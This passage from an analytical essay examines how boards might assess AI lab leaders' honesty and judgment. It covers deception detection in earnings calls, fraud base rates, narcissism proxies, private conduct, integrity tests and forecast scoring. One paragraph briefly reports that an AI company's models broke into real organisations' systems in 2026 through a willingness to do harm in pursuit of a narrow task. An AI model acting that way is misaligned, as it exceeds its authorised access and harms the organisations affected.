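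A program then counted words by category. Most categories came from an existing psychological dictionary, including words for "I" and "we", anxiety, anger, certainty and hesitation. After reading ten transcripts from quarters that companies later restated, Larcker and Zakolyukina added others, including one for appeals to common knowledge, such as "you know" and "everybody knows". They also created separate categories for extreme positive words, such as "fantastic", and extreme negative words, using the dictionary's strongest emotion words and added synonyms. They adjusted the resulting 19 measures for how long each person spoke.

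They combined the measures in a standard statistical model, a logistic regression:

Probability that the speech is deceptive = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₉*x*₁₉))

Each *x* is one of the measures, and each *b* is a weight that the computer calculates to fit the known cases. A large positive weight means that deception is more likely when there are more words of that kind.

A model can fit the data used to build it and still fail on new cases, so Larcker and Zakolyukina tested theirs on calls that weren't used to fit it. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They ran this procedure ten times, dividing the data differently each time.

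The measure of success was the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen deceptive call a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Definition of deception | Share of chief executives' calls | Score, chief executives | Score, chief financial officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement with any sign of trouble | 13.6% | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| Irregularity, or an error in revenue or core expenses | 9.5% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
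| Irregularity, such as a fraud investigation | 7.9% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| SEC enforcement action | 1.6% | 63.0% | 66.8% |

Larcker and Zakolyukina summarise this result as 6 to 16% better than a random guess. That is well beyond what luck would produce, and the model did as well as or better than most of the accounting-based methods they compared it with, but it is still far from a usable test of one person. Under the SEC definition of deception, an investigator who flagged the tenth of chief executives' calls with the highest scores would have caught 25% of the deceptive calls and wrongly flagged 10% of the truthful ones. Because truthful calls were so much more common, about 96 of every 100 flagged calls would have been truthful according to the labels.

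Deceptive chief executives used extreme positive words more often and anxiety words less often, and they appealed more often to common knowledge. In a typical sample of 2,900 words, an extra 29 words appealing to common knowledge were associated with roughly double the odds of deception. Deceptive chief financial officers also appealed more often to common knowledge, but they used more negations rather than more extreme positive words.

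Some of these patterns may belong to particular people rather than to lying. The same executive's calls could appear in both the fitting data and the test data, so the model might have learned to recognise individuals. Larcker and Zakolyukina checked this by comparing executives with their own earlier calls. The model still beat chance by a similar margin, which suggests that it was detecting more than individual speaking habits. But references to common knowledge, such as "everybody knows", were no longer linked to deception, so an assessor would be wrong to treat them as a sign of lying. For chief executives, using "I" less often became a sign instead.

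Both the "deceptive" and "truthful" labels can be wrong. Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledge that an executive may not have known the accounts were wrong, in which case a "deceptive" call was honest. Some "truthful" calls must also have concerned frauds that nobody discovered. Such errors usually make a method look weaker than it is. But executives at a company in trouble may talk differently because business is bad, and a model could detect the trouble without detecting any lie.

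### The voice

In the same issue of the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Jessen Hobson, William Mayew and Mohan Venkatachalam studied executives' voices in *Analyzing Speech to Detect Financial Misreporting*. They looked for signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct conflicts with their view of themselves. They first checked in a laboratory that commercial voice-analysis software responded to misreporting, then ran it on recordings of chief executives' earnings calls. Companies whose chief executives showed more vocal signs of dissonance were more likely to restate their accounts later because of irregularities. The method was 11% better than chance, about the same as methods based on the accounts.

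The software, Layered Voice Analysis, did poorly in a more direct test. In a study reported in 2007, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked arrestees in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use, then tested their urine. Layered Voice Analysis and a competing program caught only about 15% of those who lied. The settings are very different, and the arrestees may have felt no dissonance about lying to an interviewer. But a leader who feels justified in misleading the public may feel none either, so the method could miss that leader's lies too.

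### Machine learning

In 2023 Steven Hyde of Boise State University and colleagues reported much higher accuracy with a machine-learning model. According to the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, the researchers identified chief executives who had committed very serious fraud and assembled a sample of similar executives. Their model was right 85% of the time, compared with about 65% for earlier statistical methods.

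They then used it to study financial analysts, whose job includes questioning chief executives. Analysts generally viewed a company more favourably when its chief executive was deceptive. They became harder to fool after the same executive had deceived them repeatedly, but the analysts with the best reputations were the slowest to learn. Hyde thinks the usual tendency to believe people is stronger in star analysts because they assume that nobody would lie to them. The directors and investors closest to a lab leader are often distinguished too, and may make the same assumption.

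Hyde's team built a second model to measure how suspicious an executive sounded. Sounding suspicious was only weakly linked to lying, which fits Levine's view that demeanour misleads people.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If 10% of executives are deceptive, a program that classifies everyone as honest is 90% accurate but detects no deception. The 85% figure also comes from executives involved in very serious fraud and others like them, and smaller or more ambiguous lies are probably harder to detect.

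Language models can use context that word counts ignore, but what they learn from one kind of lie may not help them detect another. In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023) trained a model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It classified nearly 80% of them correctly after training on all three kinds, but its accuracy fell close to chance when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third.

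General-purpose language models can also be badly biased when they judge whether people are lying. In one set of results from experiments that Markowitz and Levine published in 2025, models recognised 86% of lies but only 20% of truths, because they judged most people to be lying. Models have improved since those experiments, and a newer one might do better, but anyone who offers a lie detector of this kind should have to report both figures.

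Language models may be more useful for training human interviewers. In one experiment, people practised strategic use of evidence on suspects played by an AI system, and the skill carried over to interviews with human mock suspects. Their advantage over people who had only read instructions was not very robust.

### How common corporate fraud is

The value of any of these methods depends on the base rate of deception. Counting known frauds underestimates that rate, because some frauds are never detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many go undetected.

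After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to be detected at those companies than at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, the difference in detection rates indicates how much fraud normally goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of fraud is normally detected. They estimated that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval: 7% to 14%). The estimate of hidden fraud is a lower bound, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some.

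A broader definition gives a much higher figure. Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) reports that the same research estimated that 41% of companies materially misstate their accounts. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that between 10% and 22% of companies misreport each year.

Ten per cent is a reasonable starting point, but it is a figure for companies and does not mean that one chief executive in ten is dishonest. A subordinate may be responsible for a fraud, and some chief executives lie about things unrelated to securities, possibly including the safety of their products.

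### What a flag would mean

The table below applies the earlier screening formula to 1,000 hypothetical leaders, 100 of whom are deceptive. The first row uses Bond and DePaulo's figures for unaided people. The other two use the accuracies Hyde's team gave for older methods and for its own, assuming each method is as good at catching deceptive leaders as at clearing honest ones.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Deceptive leaders flagged | Honest leaders flagged | Share of flagged leaders who are deceptive | Share of cleared leaders who are deceptive |
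|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% and 61% | 47 | 351 | 12% | 9% |
| 65% and 65% | 65 | 315 | 17% | 6% |
| 85% and 85% | 85 | 135 | 39% | 2% |

An unaided judge's suspicion raises the probability that a leader is deceptive only from 10% to 12%. Even with the best method, about three in five of the leaders it flags are honest. For a flagged leader to be more likely deceptive than honest, a method that catches 85% of deceptive leaders would have to clear more than 90% of honest ones.

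The answer also changes with the base rate. The 39% falls to 30% if the base rate is 7%, the low end of the confidence interval, and rises to 48% if it is 14%, the high end. If deception includes any material misstatement, and 41% of companies make one, the figure is 80%. So an assessor has to decide what counts as deception before interpreting a flag.

If errors on each call were independent, a board that ran the 85% method on four earnings calls a year would flag an honest chief executive at least once in about 48% of years. If the errors instead came from that person's usual way of talking, the board might flag the same honest executive every quarter and mistake the repeated flags for confirmation of deception.

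A flag with a 39% chance of being right could still justify looking at documents, because that takes little effort and does the leader little harm. It could not justify dismissing anyone, and publishing it would be unfair to the majority of flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

### Applying the methods to lab leaders

The speech models were trained on cases of accounting fraud, and there is no good reason to assume that lies about AI safety sound the same. An executive who hides a loss usually knows the true figure, whereas a lab leader who says an AI system is safe enough to release is making a judgment and may know of evidence on both sides. A more powerful language model wouldn't solve this, because nobody has a set of safety statements reliably labelled as lies or truths to test it on.

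The word lists would also cause mistakes, because discussing AI calls for some of the listed words whether or not the speaker is honest. Larcker and Zakolyukina's extreme positive category includes words beginning with "careful" and "secur", so a chief executive who describes careful testing and secure systems would look more deceptive in their model. One who admits to being worried or fearful about AI would look less deceptive, because deceptive chief executives used fewer anxiety words.

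Suitable speech is also scarce. Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk (at Tesla) have spoken on earnings calls for years. But SpaceX and Anthropic listed only in 2026, as of July OpenAI was still preparing to list, and Hassabis, Page and Brin do not regularly speak on Alphabet's calls. Lab leaders give plenty of interviews and speeches, but a model built on earnings calls might fail on those as badly as Loconte's model did on an unfamiliar kind of statement. Comparing a leader's speech with their own past speech requires statements already known to be truthful, which an assessor who doubts the leader does not have.

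Rehearsal and editing weaken the evidence further. Investor relations consultants told Larcker and Zakolyukina that executives sometimes prepare extensively for likely questions. Yet the scripted part of a call was as informative as the unscripted part, perhaps because executives kept their own habits of speech when delivering a script. A speech drafted by a language model may not preserve those habits. Hyde warned that leaders could run their speeches through a detection program and change the wording until it passed. Lab leaders have some of the best tools for such rewriting, and using them to draft a speech is not in itself dishonest.

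Evasion is easier to identify than lying. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* that executives failed to answer about 11% of analysts' questions. A non-answer is not a lie, and the executive may have a good reason for it, such as protecting a trade secret or following legal advice. But a board can list the questions a leader did not answer and ask them again in writing, without guessing what the leader was thinking.

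All these methods look for signs that speakers don't believe what they are saying or are hiding something they know, so none of them can detect a sincere mistake. A leader who has persuaded themselves that a dangerous model is safe will show no discomfort, will have nothing to hide and may speak with complete conviction. Even a perfect lie detector would probably have cleared the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, who seem to have believed in their risk models.

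## Personality and private conduct as predictors of misconduct

An assessor who cannot tell whether a leader is lying might instead consider whether the leader is prone to lying. Researchers have looked for signs of this in executives' personalities, their lives outside work and their earlier dealings with shareholders. Some of this evidence, such as a criminal record, is useful because a leader cannot change it in the way they can rehearse a speech.

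### Personality without a questionnaire

Most of this research concerns narcissism, a grandiose view of oneself combined with a need for others to confirm it. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, which includes statements such as "I like to look at myself in the mirror". Few chief executives will fill it in. According to *Study of CEO Narcissism and Corporate R&D Investment*, narcissistic leaders often refuse or answer untruthfully.

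Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, worked from public documents instead. Their index combines five measures:

- how prominent the chief executive's photograph is in the annual report
- how prominently the company's press releases feature the chief executive
- how often the chief executive uses words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- the chief executive's cash pay compared with that of the next-highest-paid executive
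- the same comparison for other pay, such as shares

Chatterjee and Hambrick scored 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies for narcissism between 1992 and 2004. Those with high scores changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but performed no better or worse on average than other companies. These findings may concern judgment, but they don't concern honesty. An investor who owns shares in many companies can ignore the extremes because they roughly cancel out, but the extremes matter much more if a leader's worst result could be a catastrophe.

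In a later paper, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), Chatterjee and Hambrick predicted that narcissistic chief executives would respond less than others to objective measures of their performance and be more emboldened by praise. A narcissistic lab leader might give too little weight to a failed safety test and too much to flattering press coverage.

Another group of researchers measured the signatures of more than 500 chief financial officers, taken from notarised statements to the SEC. They drew a rectangle around the outermost points of each signature and calculated its area per letter, according to Maryland Smith (2018), the University of Maryland's business school. *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ham, Lang and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which narcissism predicted misreporting, and signature size predicted it through its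 link with narcissism. Companies' accounting became more aggressive after they appointed a chief financial officer with a large signature, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Study links CFO narcissism, poor accounting choices* (2018).

The results for chief executives were different. Those with large signatures spent more on research and acquisitions and were paid more, although their companies were less profitable. But the researchers found no evidence that they had manipulated the accounts, according to Maryland Smith (2017). So even if signature size measures narcissism, it predicted poor investments by chief executives but not dishonesty.

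### Whether the measures detect narcissism

Chatterjee and Hambrick checked their index by asking five securities analysts to rate the narcissism of 39 of the chief executives. The ratings correlated very highly with the index, at 0.82. But each analyst gave a single rating based on a short definition, and may have been reacting to the same public image that the index measures.

Larger tests have been less favourable. In an online simulation, 601 people played the part of a chief executive and made choices such as how large their photograph should be. Their index scores from these choices were only moderately correlated with their scores on the standard questionnaire, and a second test with 97 managing directors gave a similar result. The same person's index score also differed depending on whether the imaginary company had just had a good or bad year. So a large photograph, like a reputation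 for charisma, may be a result of success.

If the parts of the index all measure one trait, they should rise and fall together. A review of 43 studies covering almost 15,000 chief executives found adequate consistency in only six. The other 37 fell short or reported no evidence of it. The reviewer then tried to reproduce the index in three new samples and did not get acceptable results.

Similarly, a chief executive's large signature may reflect the job rather than personality. In PsyPost's *A psychologist spent 50 years studying egos*, an early researcher on signatures describes measuring those a professor had put in his books since his first year at college. They mostly grew as he advanced, with a large increase by the time he had finished his doctorate and joined a university faculty. The researcher concluded that signature size was related to self-esteem and awareness of status.

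The choice of measure can change the direction of a finding. Honsová et al. report that narcissism has weak or negative links with company performance when executives rate themselves, but small positive links when others rate them. Measures based on photographs, pay and signatures give mixed results.

Some people nevertheless want boards to use remote measures. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) introduced one based on LinkedIn profiles, and emlyon business school argues that such tools can help employees, investors and directors recognise narcissistic managers. emlyon also reports that Junge's team gave managers without a profile the lowest possible score. That may do little harm in a large sample, but an individual being screened could get the lowest score by deleting their account. Ham, who helped develop the signature measure, said that boards should not simply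 avoid executives with large signatures, and that the research wasn't meant to promote signature size as a measure of narcissism.

Chatterjee and Hambrick's index would be especially unreliable for lab leaders. Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar a year, so he would score at the bottom on relative cash pay whatever his personality.

### Legal records and spending

Studies of conduct avoid the problem of inferring personality from a photograph, but they depend on people behaving consistently in different parts of their lives. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people do. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted that child's honesty in another.

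*Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) tested whether executives who break the law in private are more likely to commit fraud at work. In their 2012 working paper, Davidson and colleagues compared 109 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting fraud with 109 similar companies that it had not. Licensed private investigators looked for convictions the chief executives had received before the fraud began, for anything from speeding to drug offences and domestic violence.

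About 20% of chief executives at the fraudulent companies had a record, compared with 4.5% at the other companies. Twelve chief executives at the fraudulent companies had committed a serious offence, and none at the other companies had. After adjusting for industry and past performance, Davidson and colleagues estimated that a company whose chief executive had a record was about 120% more likely to commit fraud in the next year.

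Companies with weak controls might both hire lawbreakers and commit more fraud, so the researchers compared the chief executive and the chief financial officer within each of 75 fraudulent companies. The SEC was 42% more likely to name an executive as responsible if that executive had a record. Differences between companies can't explain this result, but investigators may have been readier to blame someone with a record. The study also covers only frauds that the SEC detected and pursued.

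Davidson and colleagues also looked at whether chief executives owned cars that cost more than $75,000, boats longer than 25 feet or homes worth more than twice the local norm. Those who did were no more likely to commit fraud themselves. But under chief executives who owned none of these, other insiders were much less likely to commit fraud, and the estimated risk of an honest but serious accounting error was about 41% lower. The researchers attribute this to frugal executives keeping tighter control of their companies. An executive's luxury purchases are therefore a plausible reason to look at the company's controls, but they are weak grounds for doubting the executive's honesty. The thresholds would also barely distinguish between lab leaders, most of whom are extremely wealthy.

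### Marital infidelity

Infidelity is closer to dishonesty than speeding is, since it usually involves deceiving someone. In 2015 hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the names and billing addresses of paying customers to professionals with and without records of misconduct.

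| Group | People with alleged or recorded misconduct | Paying users among them | Paying users in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with financial advisers | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with senior executives | 569 | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The comparison groups were similar in age, and those for police officers and advisers also had similar experience and worked in the same places. For advisers, earlier professional misconduct was still a better predictor than use of the site.

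Griffin and colleagues then examined 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 chief financial officers of American public companies between 2008 and 2014. Of these, 47 chief executives and 48 chief financial officers were paying users of the site. In an average year, 5.6% of companies faced a shareholder class action or had misstated their accounts. If either of the top two executives was a user, the probability roughly doubled, rising by 5.6 percentage points. Use of the site by other senior executives made no difference, which is some evidence against company-wide culture as the explanation.

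The result for companies depends on only 95 people. Paying customers of one website are also an unusual subset of unfaithful spouses, and may be less careful than others and so worse at hiding misconduct at work. A class action is an accusation, and the company may have done nothing wrong. Griffin and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics of companies and regions, but acknowledged that they could not fully rule out that troubled companies choose unethical leaders.

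### Deceiving shareholders in an earlier deal

A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If the company pretends it granted the option on an earlier day, when the price was lower, the executive gains at the shareholders' expense. Many American executives benefited from this practice, called backdating, in the 1990s and early 2000s, often in secret.

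Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, used the backdating of stock options as a measure of character. From the period 1992 to 2009, they identified 249 chief executives as "suspect" because their option grants repeatedly carried unusually favorable dates. That is about five times as many as chance would produce, so roughly 50 of the 249 may have been lucky.

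Among companies run by suspect chief executives, 8.82% committed fraud, compared with 2.94% of similar-sized companies in the same industries. The companies with suspect chief executives also made more acquisitions and more often met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts.

A company that tolerates backdating probably has weak controls, which make other frauds easier. Biggerstaff and colleagues therefore studied what happened when a new chief executive arrived. Signs of earnings manipulation increased after chief executives suspected of backdating took over, mainly when they came from outside the company. This makes it more likely that the leader contributed to the change, though a board that wanted more aggressive accounts might have hired someone willing to produce them.

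Backdating is the most relevant of these measures to a lab leader's honesty because it involves misleading people who relied on the executive at work. It therefore requires the least guesswork about whether behaviour in one part of life carries over to another. An assessor could look for similar conduct at the leader's earlier companies, such as misleading investors or concealing a personal interest in a transaction.

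### Integrity tests in hiring

Employers have long used written tests to predict which applicants will steal or break rules. Some tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many employees steal, whether a manager should dismiss someone for taking something small, and what the applicant has taken from past employers. Others cover traits such as dependability and impulsiveness without mentioning theft.

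Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt combined 665 results, covering 576,460 data points, in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' later ratings of job performance, which is similar to the correlation for structured interviews. The tests also predicted theft, absenteeism and disciplinary problems. A report version, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone.

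Nearly twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter rules about which studies to include and estimated the correlation with job performance at only 0.15. The correlation with misconduct at work was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 when the data came from employers' records.

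Someone who admits on a test to stealing will probably admit it again on a later questionnaire, so the 0.42 may partly measure willingness to confess. But employers miss a lot of theft, so the lower figures probably understate how well the tests work.

Defenders of the tests replied in the same journal. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (*Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, 2012) objected that the new analysis used only part of the evidence, included scales that weren't integrity tests and had important faults in its calculations. Harris, Jones and colleagues (*Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, 2012) said its results confirmed that the tests were meaningfully related to misconduct, and attributed its cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (*The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion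 Criteria, and Transparency*, 2012) answered that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria.

Neither side was studying chief executives, and faking is a much bigger danger when choosing one. A shop that hires hundreds of people can benefit from a test that some applicants cheat on, as long as its hires are more honest on average. But a board appoints one person, so the test fails completely if that person faked the answers. Candidates for chief executive can also afford coaching, and the "right" answers to questions about stealing are obvious. Dishonest people who have reached that level have already convinced many employers and investors that they are honest, so they may be better than most at faking a test. No board could make Musk or Zuckerberg take one.

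### From a group to one person

Davidson and colleagues' figures on legal records show how little even a strong association may establish about an individual. A record works like a screening test with a sensitivity of 20%, the share of chief executives at fraudulent companies who had one. Its specificity is 95.5%, because 4.5% of the others had one too. If 10% of companies commit fraud, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, the probability that a chief executive with a record runs a fraudulent company is:

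0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.045) ≈ 0.33

A record more than triples the probability that a chief executive's company is committing fraud, but two out of three chief executives with a record run companies that are not. A clean record offers little reassurance, since it lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.5%.

The 33% estimate may well be too high. Only about five chief executives in the comparison group had a record, so the true share among honest companies could plausibly be 10%, which would lower the estimate to 18%. The study also counted only frauds that led to SEC action, which are much rarer than fraud in general. Larcker and Zakolyukina linked 1.6% of chief executives' earnings calls to SEC enforcement, and using that as the base rate gives an estimate of about 7%.

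Such a signal can still help someone who monitors many companies. Auditors already treat leaders' personal misconduct as a sign of risk, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal*. A record of personal misconduct, like a flag from a speech model, can justify a more thorough check of the accounts, but it can't justify dismissing anyone.

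### Whether to look at private life at all

Griffin and colleagues defended their use of stolen data by arguing that it was already public and that journalists and other academics also use hacked data. They published only statistics, whereas a board that looked up its own chief executive in the same data would expose that person and probably their spouse, who has no power over AI and did not choose the scrutiny. European data protection law gives special protection to information about someone's sex life, partly because exposing it can be so harmful.

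Screening people on their private conduct can also discriminate. Whether someone has a traffic conviction depends partly on how they drive and partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warns that rejecting everyone with a criminal record can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one race without good reason. It advises employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it is relevant to the job. Using personality tests can also be illegal. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled against a company that had used a test capable of revealing mental disorders to help decide promotions.

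Diagnosing public figures from a distance has a bad history. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. More than a thousand said he was not. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they had not examined. The rule doesn't bind directors or journalists, but they usually have less training than those psychiatrists and no better evidence.

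Dey (2022), who worked on the study of legal records, argues that boards should consider how executives behave outside work. The argument is stronger for lab leaders because their mistakes could harm people who never agreed to rely on them. Governments already examine the debts, convictions and foreign contacts of officials who need access to secrets, and a lab leader may have more influence than most of those officials.

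Leaders with great power warrant more questions, but only if the answers are informative. A board has good reason to investigate whether a leader has deceived investors, colleagues or regulators, and some reason to ask about serious recent convictions. It should also ask about debts or relationships that could give someone a hold over the leader. The evidence does not justify inferring a personality disorder from a signature or searching for affairs. A private relationship can become relevant if the leader misleads people about it. British regulators found that Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, had misled people about his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein.

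A board should ask every candidate the same questions about their private life and keep the answers confidential. Otherwise, a rival who hires a private investigator could decide which leaders face scrutiny.

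## Measuring judgment and candour from the record

An assessor can learn more about a leader's honesty and judgment from their past promises, forecasts and safety claims than from a signature or a traffic conviction. Lab leaders make many of these statements in public, so anyone can check them without the leader's cooperation. Checking them fairly is hard, because someone who already distrusts Altman, Musk or Amodei can always find a quotation that looks bad in hindsight.

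### Scoring a statement

A fair check has four steps:

1. Collect dated statements in their original wording, using a rule chosen in advance, such as every forecast in the leader's essays and testimony over five years.
2. Write down what would make each statement true, or each promise kept, and by what date. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcome does this.
3. Compare each statement with what happened, and allow "impossible to tell" as a result.
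4. For each false statement or unkept promise, find out what the speaker knew and intended at the time.

Private statements, such as what Altman told OpenAI's board about safety reviews, need witnesses and documents instead.

A false statement is an honest error, though possibly a careless one, if the speaker believed it. Someone who makes a promise sincerely and later breaks it has failed in integrity but has not lied. A leader may announce, before a promise comes due, that they no longer intend to keep it, and explain why. That is honest, but people who relied on the promise still lose out and have reason to rely less on the next one.

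Anthropic's account of its 2026 security incidents, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems, shows why the fourth step matters. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, also attributed them to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company added that it had already described both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back, and that Dario Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better.

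The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can do harm to finish a task without having a harmful goal. But Anthropic already knew about both tendencies. To tell a careless simplification from an attempt to mislead, an assessor would need to find out who drafted the letter, what they had read and whether Amodei approved it.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For *N* forecasts:

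Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose a leader gives each of five events a 90% chance, and three of them happen. Each event that happened adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each that didn't adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 1.65, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.33. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

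The score also rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability *p* but states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

Five forecasts are too few to establish much. Even a forecaster whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten would get three or fewer out of five right about 8% of the time, if the events were independent.

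Lab leaders rarely give probabilities. A partial exception appears in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, which quotes Musk as "100%" sure that an AI system will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. That forecast will score either 0 or 1, once someone decides how to measure combined intelligence. Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, which no outcome could contradict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still counts his statement as a miss.

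Amodei's best-known forecast is easier to score but still disputed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took this to mean all code written anywhere. On that reading the prediction was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached that conclusion after six months, though it noted that the true share across industries is hard to measure. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. There would be much less to dispute if someone had agreed with him in March on whose code would count.

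The Ledger also records a miss for Musk, who predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But by August 2026 it had settled only five of its 12 forecasts, at most one for each of these three leaders. It also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less likely than average to come true.

A leader's wrong forecasts are more informative when compared with other people's forecasts over the same period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

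Being a year early about code is a respectable result compared with the large errors some other forecasters made. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

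An accurate forecasting record is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. Lab leaders see unreleased models, and they benefit from predicting fast progress whether or not they believe in it, because such predictions attract investors and staff. The forecasts were also not independent, because the surprising speed of progress settled many of them at once. Anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have done well. A leader who correctly predicts how fast models will improve can still misjudge how dangerous they will be.

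*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is a better model for a leader who wants their judgment tested, because it contains dated, measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75% as more data came in. The result also depended on the averaging method. Treating every prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the original data. A board could ask a lab leader for similar forecasts each year, including the number of serious security incidents and failed safety tests, and agree beforehand how to combine the results.

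### Overconfidence and luck

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate judged chief executives' confidence by how they handled their own stock options. A chief executive's salary, reputation and wealth already depend heavily on one company, so it is prudent to exercise the options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they still held options five years after receiving them even though the share price was at least 67% above the exercise price.

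Malmendier and Tate studied large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Overconfident chief executives invested more when their companies had plenty of cash and cut back more when they did not, especially at companies that would have had to issue shares to raise money. Malmendier and Tate suggest that these executives overrated their own projects and so thought the market undervalued their shares, which left them willing to spend cash but reluctant to sell shares. Holding on to stock options, which was treated as a sign of overconfidence, could instead mean that executives knew good news was coming. That is less likely, because on average they did not profit from waiting.

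This measure would work badly for lab leaders. Founders such as Zuckerberg have a reason to keep their shares even if they aren't optimistic, because the shares give them control. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so he had no options to exercise early or late. Even where the measure works, it detects excessive faith in a company's value, which a leader can have while being properly cautious about its models.

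An assessor who looks at results instead risks outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants read about decisions such as whether to perform a risky operation, along with the odds and the result. They rated the same decision as better when the patient survived, although the surgeon could not have known the outcome in advance.

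A lab leader who skips a safety test and releases a model that turns out to be harmless made the same decision as one whose untested model causes a disaster. To judge that decision, a board should give reviewers the documents the leader had at the time, without telling them the outcome. Outcomes are informative over a long series of decisions because luck tends to even out, which is why Brier scores work, but rare catastrophes don't provide such a series.

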